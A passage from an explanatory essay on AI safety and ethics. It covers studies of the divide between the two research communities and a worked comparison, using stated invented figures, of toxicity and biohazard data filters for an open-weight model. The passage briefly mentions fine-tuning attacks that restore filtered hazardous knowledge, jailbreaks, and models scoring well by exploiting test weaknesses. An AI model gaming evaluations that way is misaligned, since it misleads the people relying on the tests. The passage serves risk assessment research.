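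Häggström cites an earlier experiment by Friedrich (2023) in which people who had first read about safety concerns showed more support for dealing with problems in AI ethics, the opposite of a distraction effect.

Neither experiment can show what a legislature or a company does. Participants can rate every risk as more worrying, because raising one rating doesn't require lowering another. But a legislature that spends a day on biological weapons has one day fewer for hiring software. Ranking the risks would have forced participants to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings but based their conclusion on the ratings. They also measured the effect of a few headlines on one occasion, while officials and executives may hear the same warnings for years from people who lobby them.

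*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show who sets institutions' agendas or who gets funding. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide documented harms.

Evidence about legislatures is more anecdotal. The UK House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears about human extinction must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. At least some legislators therefore knew of the danger and resisted it. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to a case of displacement, because its drafters removed discrimination from the compulsory list, but they gave a legal reason for doing so. A proper test would count the hearings,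 bills and amendments on bias in many legislatures before and after 2023, then check whether the counts fell most where politicians talked most about catastrophe.

### Two research communities

The division between AI safety and AI ethics researchers is well documented. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They used 216 keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the remaining 9.5% as mixed. They classified authors by their papers in the same way, then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

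They report that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors from the same camp. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both because a collaboration between the camps counts against each of them but only once in the total. All three percentages fit if, out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two:

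47 / (47 + 17) ≈ 73%  36 / (36 + 17) ≈ 68%  (47 + 36) / 100 = 83%

This arithmetic does not account for authors who work on both subjects, who made up 51% of the network, so the 83.1% seems to describe only the specialists. They are considerably separated, since if they chose partners at random, about half of their collaborations would be within one camp. But the field as a whole is less divided than one would conclude from the 83.1% alone, because half of its regular authors have used the vocabulary of both sides.

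Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the camps as fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 86.4% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this fragility comes from the way researchers cluster around a few prolific colleagues. Their measure of distance is better evidence of a divide. They found that 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs of researchers were connected within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

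In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers all came from two specialist conferences, while many of the safety papers came from the websites of 35 laboratories and other organisations. Terms such as "injustice" and "facial recognition" were typical of the ethics papers, and terms about catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks were typical of the safety papers.

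Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that safety and ethics researchers both study, including opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and a lack of transparency about data. The two literatures have become more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. The two researchers warn that some of this similarity may only reflect people using the same AI tools to write. One of them assigned all the categories alone, so another reader might assign them differently.

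Neither study measured money or staff, so neither can show that the two agendas compete for them. Researchers who seldom write papers together aren't necessarily competing, and those who publish together every year may still apply for the same grant. A map of co-authors would look the same whether funding for both subjects had doubled or one had grown at the other's expense.

Keeping the two agendas apart can do harm even when they don't compete for resources. Auditing a hazard filter for regional bias requires experts on weapons and experts on bias. No such audit appears to have been published, as one would expect if these experts rarely work together. *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, by Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, recommends that institutions assign different concerns to different teams and settle disputed claims by experiment where they can. Separate teams would protect each subject's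 budget, but a developer should still make one person responsible for audits that need both kinds of expertise.

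## A worked assessment of four filtering plans

The company in the legal example still has to choose its filters. It wants to publish the weights of a text-only, 200-billion-parameter model and has already removed illegal material from the corpus. It can leave the remaining text alone, filter out toxic text, filter out hazardous biology, or use both filters. To compare these plans, it trains a smaller model on each version of the corpus and gives all four the post-training planned for the real product. A separate team then fine-tunes each model on 300 million tokens of biology papers to see how much hazardous knowledge comes back.

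The table gives the results, using invented figures.

| | No filter | Toxicity filter | Hazard filter | Both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that draw a toxic answer after post-training | 8% | 11% | 8% | 11% |
| Hazardous biology questions answered correctly after retraining | 62% | 62% | 38% | 38% |
| Over-flagging ratio | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Harmless biology questions answered correctly | 70% | 69% | 66% | 65% |
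| Text lost | 0% | 4% | 5% | 8.5% |
| Cost | $0 | $0.4 million | $0.6 million | $0.8 million |

Lower scores are better for everything except harmless biology. The directions of the effects follow published results where there are any. The toxicity filter leaves the finished model slightly more toxic, as clean training data did in Li and colleagues' experiments. The hazard filter limits what retraining can restore, as O'Brien and colleagues found, and makes the model slightly worse at harmless biology, as Rathi and Radford found. The audit by Stranisci and colleagues gives some support for the toxicity filter's ratio, but the hazard filter's ratio of 1.5 is a guess, because nobody has published a similar audit of hazard filters.

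The last column takes some care to work out. Some pages, such as abusive posts about a disease outbreak, trigger both filters, and the company should count them once. If these pages make up 0.5% of the text, the two filters together remove

4% + 5% − 0.5% = 8.5%.

The over-flagging ratio compares harmless pages from one region with harmless pages from everywhere else. In this region infectious disease is common and many people write in a local variety of English. The toxicity filter removes 6% of the region's harmless pages and 3% of other people's, and the hazard filter removes 6% and 4%. If 0.5% of each group's harmless pages trigger both filters, the combined ratio is

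(6 + 6 − 0.5) / (3 + 4 − 0.5) = 11.5 / 6.5 ≈ 1.8.

Adding the hazard filter to the toxicity filter lowers the ratio from 2.0 to 1.8, but the region loses almost twice as many harmless pages, and the gap between the groups widens from 3 percentage points to 5. A company that reported only the ratio could present the change as an improvement.

### Discarding plans

The law would already rule out any plan that kept illegal material. It is harder to tell whether the EU's Code of Practice allows the company to publish a model without a hazard filter. The Code forbids going ahead while the assessed risk is unacceptable, but the company has to define "unacceptable" itself. It can't complete the legal check until it has a rule for doing so, and all four plans remain under consideration for now.

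The model with no filter equals or beats the one with only the toxicity filter on every row of the table, so the toxicity filter alone is a dominated plan. Using both filters is also dominated, because the hazard filter alone equals or beats the combination on every row. The company can discard these two plans without deciding how much over-flagging matters compared with weapons, because neither plan beats its alternative on any of the six measures.

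This conclusion depends heavily on the top row. If the toxicity filter made the finished model even slightly less toxic, neither of the discarded plans would be dominated. Suppose that repeating the training with a different random starting point typically changes the toxicity rate by 2 points (one standard deviation). The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of

√2 × 2 ≈ 2.8 points,

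so the 3-point gap could easily be chance. Four runs of each plan would reduce this to 1.4 points and make the gap more convincing. The company can afford the repeats with small models.

A rejected plan could also be worth reconsidering if the table is missing a relevant measure. Many open-weight developers publish the base model along with the finished one, and the toxicity filter makes a base model less abusive. If this company did the same, it would need a row for the base model's toxicity, and the toxicity filter would score best in that row. Rewriting toxic passages instead of deleting them would be a separate plan with its own column. The rest of the example assumes that the company publishes only the finished model and that repeated runs confirm the gap.

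### Would a fifth plan remove the conflict?

The two remaining plans are no filter and the hazard filter. Choosing between them involves a trade-off because the hazard filter keeps out dangerous knowledge but also removes harmless biology and writing from one region. A more precise filter would remove less of both, and the obvious candidate is one that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents.

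The company might find that token filtering leaves hazardous knowledge at 36% after retraining, raises the harmless biology score from 66% to 68% and cuts the text lost from 5% to 2%, for an extra $0.3 million. These figures are also invented. The filter might still remove harmless text from the region 1.5 times as often as from elsewhere, but the rates would be 2.4% and 1.6%, so the gap would shrink from 2 percentage points to 0.8.

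Rathi and Radford's comparison of the two methods gives some reason to expect such an improvement. They tested each method at many thresholds, so their result is less likely to be due to a badly chosen threshold for either filter.

Token filtering has to examine all the text, whereas a word list can be used to skip further checks on most documents. The token classifier can be small, though. Rathi and Radford found that one with 65 million parameters, trained on educational web pages, identified medical tokens better than a general-purpose one with 395 million. Unlike document classifiers, token classifiers could also learn from poor labels, so the company might need less work from experts.

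Even on these figures, token filtering doesn't fully remove the conflict, because the model still knows less harmless biology than it would with no filter. The evidence also comes from medicine and from models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. When Glarou and Jaggi repeated the experiment, token filtering harmed the model's knowledge of biology more than document filtering did, though it also removed more medical knowledge. A company about to train a model a hundred times larger should test the method before relying on it.

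Another plan is to add documents containing false biology, so that the model learns the wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues tried this and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Training on the false documents often increased the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough about the subject to exploit weaknesses in the test.

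### Fixed thresholds

Under a threshold rule, the company sets a limit for each result in advance and rejects any plan that exceeds one. Suppose it allows a score of at most 50% on the hazardous questions after retraining, and a gap of at most 3 points between the region's harmless pages and everyone else's. The unfiltered model fails because it scores 62% on the hazardous questions. The hazard filter passes, with a score of 38% and a gap of 2 points.

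A score just under a limit shouldn't count as a pass, because the test may have missed something. With 868 questions, the 95% margin of error on 38% is

1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 868) ≈ 3 points.

The real attacker may also be better than the company's team. O'Brien and colleagues point out that attacks like theirs can only give a lower bound on the worst case. If the company adds 5 points for this, the hazard filter's score becomes 38 + 3 + 5 = 46%, which still passes. If the limit were 45%, the filter would pass on its raw score but fail once the margin was added. The EU's Code requires such a safety margin, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers' own rules often leave it out.

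The 50% limit is a capability threshold, which limits what a model can do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled but much harder to apply to AI, and recommend using them mainly to help set capability thresholds.

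To apply one, the company needs a probability. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked experts and skilled generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The extra risk under that condition is 1.2 percentage points.

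Suppose that this company's model would account for 1% of the extra risk, and that the hazard filter would prevent a fifth of the model's share. Both numbers are invented. The risk the model adds each year is then

no filter: 0.012 × 0.01 = 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300
hazard filter: 0.00012 × 0.8 = 0.000096, or about 1 in 10,400.

Whether either plan is acceptable depends on which regulator's threshold the company adopts. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British regulator set the maximum acceptable probability at 1 in 10,000 a year for transporting dangerous substances, while a Swiss regulator set it at 1 in a billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels. The company may publish only the filtered model under the British limit, and neither model under the Swiss one. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people would seem to call for a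 stricter limit than an accident that kills 1,000.

The main advantage of a threshold is that the company sets it before seeing the results. Once a model is finished and its release date announced, the company has a strong incentive to decide that the risk is acceptable. But the same incentive can also affect the risk estimate. A small change in the assumed 1% would move the unfiltered model below the British limit, and an outsider would struggle to prove that the change was wrong.

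Many industries use two risk thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable. Between the two, companies must reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Spending $0.6 million on a filter for a model that costs about $63 million to train would be hard to call disproportionate. But that calculation includes only the company's money, not the filter's effects on the region's writers, so the example has a separate threshold for them.

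### Weighted scores

The company could combine the measures instead of testing each one separately. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* mentions a weighted sum as one of the simpler ways to reach an overall judgement, and notes that developers' safety frameworks often don't explain how they combine risks.

A common way to do this is to score the best plan on each measure 1 and the worst 0, place the others in proportion between them, then multiply each score by the measure's weight and add the results. The company's weights add up to 100. The table shows the hazard filter's points when the scale covers all four original plans and when it covers only the remaining two.

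| | Weight | No filter, either scale | Hazard filter, four-plan scale | Hazard filter, two-plan scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hazardous knowledge | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Over-flagging | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Harmless biology | 15 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Text lost | 5 | 5 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Cost | 5 | 5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 68.9 | 50 |

The hazard filter wins when all four plans are compared but loses when only two are, even though neither remaining plan has changed and the company would never have chosen the two it removed. With the toxicity filter in the comparison, the hazard filter's ratio of 1.5 scored above zero because the toxicity filter's ratio of 2.0 was worse. After the toxicity filter was removed, 1.5 was the worst ratio left, so it scored zero.

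The company can avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale in advance. It should also tie the weights to specific amounts. A weight of 25 for over-flagging means little by itself, but people can usefully debate whether to accept a 2-point gap in lost pages for a 24-point fall in hazardous knowledge.

Weighted scores force a company to state its priorities, and they work with any number of measures. But they also let a large gain on one measure make up for any loss on another. A plan that removed everything the region had written could still rank first if it did well enough on the other measures. Totals such as 68.9 also look exact, even though the weights are made up. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

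### Expected harm

The remaining rule is to choose the plan with the least expected harm, which is the size of each harm multiplied by its probability. Let L be the harm from a catastrophe, p its yearly probability if the company uses no filter, and q its probability with the hazard filter. Let B be the extra harm that the filter does every year whether or not there is a catastrophe. The expected harms are

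no filter: pL
hazard filter: qL + B

The filter is better if qL + B is less than pL, which means

p − q > B / L.

In words, accepting extra present harm B to avoid a catastrophe of size L pays only if the probability falls by more than B/L.

Both harms have to be in the same unit. Suppose the company values the filter's present harm at $20 million a year, including the worse answers about harmless biology, the lost knowledge about the region and the cost of filtering. It values each death at $10 million, so an epidemic that killed 100,000 people would be a loss of $1 trillion. The break-even point is

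$20 million / $1 trillion = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000.

With the figures from the threshold example, the filter lowers the probability by 0.00012 − 0.000096 = 0.000024, or about 1 in 42,000. That avoids an expected $24 million of harm a year, for a net benefit of $4 million. The net benefit would be negative if the model accounted for less than about 0.83% of the extra risk instead of 1%, or if the filter prevented less than a sixth of the model's share instead of a fifth.

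The next table shows the filter's yearly net benefit, in millions of dollars, for different sizes of catastrophe and reductions in its probability. The company should filter where the net benefit is positive.

| Deaths | Loss (L) | Break-even fall | Fall of 1 in 1,000,000 | Fall of 1 in 100,000 | Fall of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $0.1 trillion | 1 in 5,000 | −19.9 | −19 | −10 |
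| 100,000 | $1 trillion | 1 in 50,000 | −19 | −10 | +80 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 trillion | 1 in 500,000 | −10 | +80 | +980 |

A tenfold larger catastrophe has the same effect as a tenfold larger fall in probability. Reducing the hazard filter's present harm, including through work on over-flagging, would also strengthen the case for it. If the company spent more on replacement pages from the region and brought B down to $12 million, the break-even point for 100,000 deaths would fall to about 1 in 83,000.

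In the institute's study, the median expert thought that the risk would rise to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and that safeguards would bring it back to 0.4%. The filter can't be credited with that reduction, because the safeguards were closed weights, protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. This company has already decided against closed weights.

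The fall in probability also depends on what else attackers can download. If an equally capable open-weight model trained on unfiltered data is already available, filtering this model's data may protect almost nobody. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies reason this way, each could behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. One answer is to calculate the benefit twice, once with competitors' models as they are and once assuming that competitors adopt the same filter, and to publish both results.

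### When nobody knows the probabilities

The calculation is only as reliable as its forecasts. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the existing studies as nascent and often speculative. Most of the forecasters expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and a partner organisation found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

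The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes how forecasters responded to the results of a randomised trial of language models and laboratory skills. Most slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, and the estimates moved closer together. The new evidence may well have made the estimates more accurate, but their convergence doesn't show this, because the forecasters had also seen one another's answers and could have moved closer together for that reason.

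If the company's estimate of 0.000024 could be wrong by up to a factor of ten either way, the true fall could be anywhere between about 1 in 420,000 and 1 in 4,200. The break-even point of 1 in 50,000 is inside that range, so the company can't choose based on expected harm alone.

Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when people can't agree on the probabilities or on how the relevant events are connected. They usually recommend choosing a plan that does tolerably well under many sets of probabilities over one that does best under a single set. The break-even formula suits this approach because the company only needs to judge whether the difference between p and q is plausibly above 1 in 50,000, without knowing either value. It can then focus its research on whatever would settle that question.

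Another long-standing method, minimax regret, uses no probabilities for the different scenarios. For each plan, the company calculates the most it could lose in any scenario compared with the best choice, then picks the plan with the smallest such loss. Assuming 100,000 deaths, the filter avoids between $2.4 million and $240 million of expected harm a year and costs $20 million. The company could therefore lose at most $17.6 million by filtering and $220 million by not filtering, so it should filter.

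The result depends on which scenarios the company includes. If it thought the filter could avoid at most $30 million a year, its largest regret from not filtering would be $10 million, and it should not filter. Anyone who wants a particular answer can get it by adding or removing an extreme scenario, so the company should choose the scenarios before it calculates anything, preferably with outsiders who disagree with one another.

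Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about separate steps, such as acquiring a pathogen, producing it and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step can't easily adjust their answer to produce a convenient total. They also recommend that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

Safety engineers have a rule of thumb that doesn't require probabilities. They prefer to make the product itself safer first, then add guards, and rely on warnings last, because guards fail and people ignore warnings. For an open-weight model, refusal training is a guard that users can remove, while a hazard filter changes the product itself. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cautions that training data doesn't control every behaviour equally well, and the toxicity filter in this example shows why the company can't assume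 that intervening earlier is always safer.

Nobody can recall published weights, so the company could offer the model on its own servers first and publish the weights later. The delay would hurt researchers who need the weights, but the company would learn how people misuse the model while it could still decide not to publish them.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If L is large enough, B/L becomes so small that almost any filter seems worthwhile. At $10 million per death, the extinction of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and the break-even point would be

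$20 million / $80 quadrillion = 1 in 4 billion.

No experiment could detect a change that small. A company that reasoned this way could justify nearly any amount of harm to the region's writers by saying it might slightly reduce the chance of extinction.

The argument also works in the opposite direction. Someone could say that a model trained on less biology would slow vaccine research and raise the chance of extinction by 1 in 4 billion. If nobody can tell which of these effects is larger, the size of the loss doesn't favour either plan.

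One reply is to ignore probabilities below some floor, such as 1 in a billion. But the floor is arbitrary, and a company could divide one serious risk into a hundred small ones that all fall below it. Setting a maximum value for L avoids that problem, but any harm above the maximum would then add nothing to the calculation, which is hard to defend when the additional victims are real people.

A more practical check is whether the recommendation depends on counting extinction. Here the filter is narrowly worthwhile when the company counts an epidemic of 100,000 deaths, for which there are at least expert forecasts. If a filter is worthwhile only when the company counts extinction, the company should say so and show evidence for each step by which the filter would prevent it.

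### Harms that people may refuse to trade

Some people would reject the whole calculation because it accepts a loss to the region's writers to make everyone else safer. The writers didn't agree to this, and their loss is close to certain, while the catastrophe may never happen. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that harms to rights, such as discrimination, may be impossible to measure on the same scale as physical or economic harms. The paper also says it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

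Established risk management practice sometimes allows a company to take on a new risk if it reduces other risks by at least as much. This may be reasonable when the people who bear the new risk also benefit from the reduction, but it is much less reasonable when a company removes knowledge about one region from a model and justifies this by greater safety somewhere else.

The company can respect this objection by first setting a limit on the harm to any group, then choosing the plan with the lowest expected harm among those that meet it. If the maximum gap were 3 points, using both filters together would fail because it has a gap of 5 points, however many deaths it might prevent. Other industries make similar exceptions. For example, Koessler and colleagues mention that American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. Koessler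 and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set limits, and regulators can also consult the public first.

A strict limit has its own problem, because publishing the unfiltered model also puts people at risk without their consent. People in the region could be among the first victims of an epidemic, especially if their hospitals are poor. They may prefer the filter, or prefer it only if the company replaces the pages they lose. Asking them is better than letting a safety team or a fairness team guess.

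On these figures, the company has a fair case for the hazard filter. It passes both fixed thresholds and narrowly wins on expected harm. It scores lower than the other remaining plan in the weighted comparison, mainly because of its results on over-flagging and harmless biology, so the company should next fund a more precise filter and replacement pages from the region.

### How the assessment can go wrong

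Mistakes in such an assessment rarely cancel out, because many favour the same plan. Suppose the base model produced toxic continuations for 45% of prompts without the toxicity filter and 30% with it. A company that compared only the base models would have seen a large benefit and might have chosen both filters. An average could then have hidden the higher removal rate for the region's harmless pages. If the region wrote 2% of all harmless pages, and the toxicity filter removed 6% of those and 3% of everyone else's, the overall removal rate would be only 3.06%.

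The tests can also mislead. If a model can score well just by picking the longest answer, it could appear to retain a good deal of knowledge even when the filter worked perfectly. A toxicity filter also leaves harmful text in the corpus. In Stranisci and colleagues' audit, none of the filters flagged 257,210 of the sentences, but the guardrails classified between 3,921 and 10,800 of these as unsafe, often for reasons, such as privacy, that the filters were not meant to cover.

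| Mistake | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| Comparing toxicity before post-training | The toxicity filter looks better than it is |
| Grading output with the classifier that filtered the corpus | The toxicity filter looks better than it is |
| Treating all unflagged text as clean | The toxicity filter looks better than it is |
| Using questions that a model can answer by picking the longest option | The hazard filter looks weaker than it is |
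| Testing hazardous knowledge only before retraining | The hazard filter looks stronger than it is |
| Stopping the retraining attack too early | The hazard filter looks stronger than it is |
| Never letting the model read hazardous papers during the test | The hazard filter looks stronger than it is |
| Testing general knowledge but not harmless biology | The hazard filter looks less damaging than it is |
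| Averaging flag rates over all groups | Both filters look fairer than they are |
| Reporting the over-flagging ratio without the gap in percentage points | Both filters together look fairer than the toxicity filter alone |
| Adding up the text lost to each filter without subtracting the overlap | Both filters together look more wasteful than they are |
| Comparing models of unequal general ability | The more damaged model looks safer than it is |
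| Crediting the filter with the effect of other safeguards | The hazard filter looks more valuable than it is |
| Ignoring unfiltered models that attackers can already download | The hazard filter looks more valuable than it is |
| Rescaling weighted scores after discarding plans | Either plan may gain; here, no filter does |
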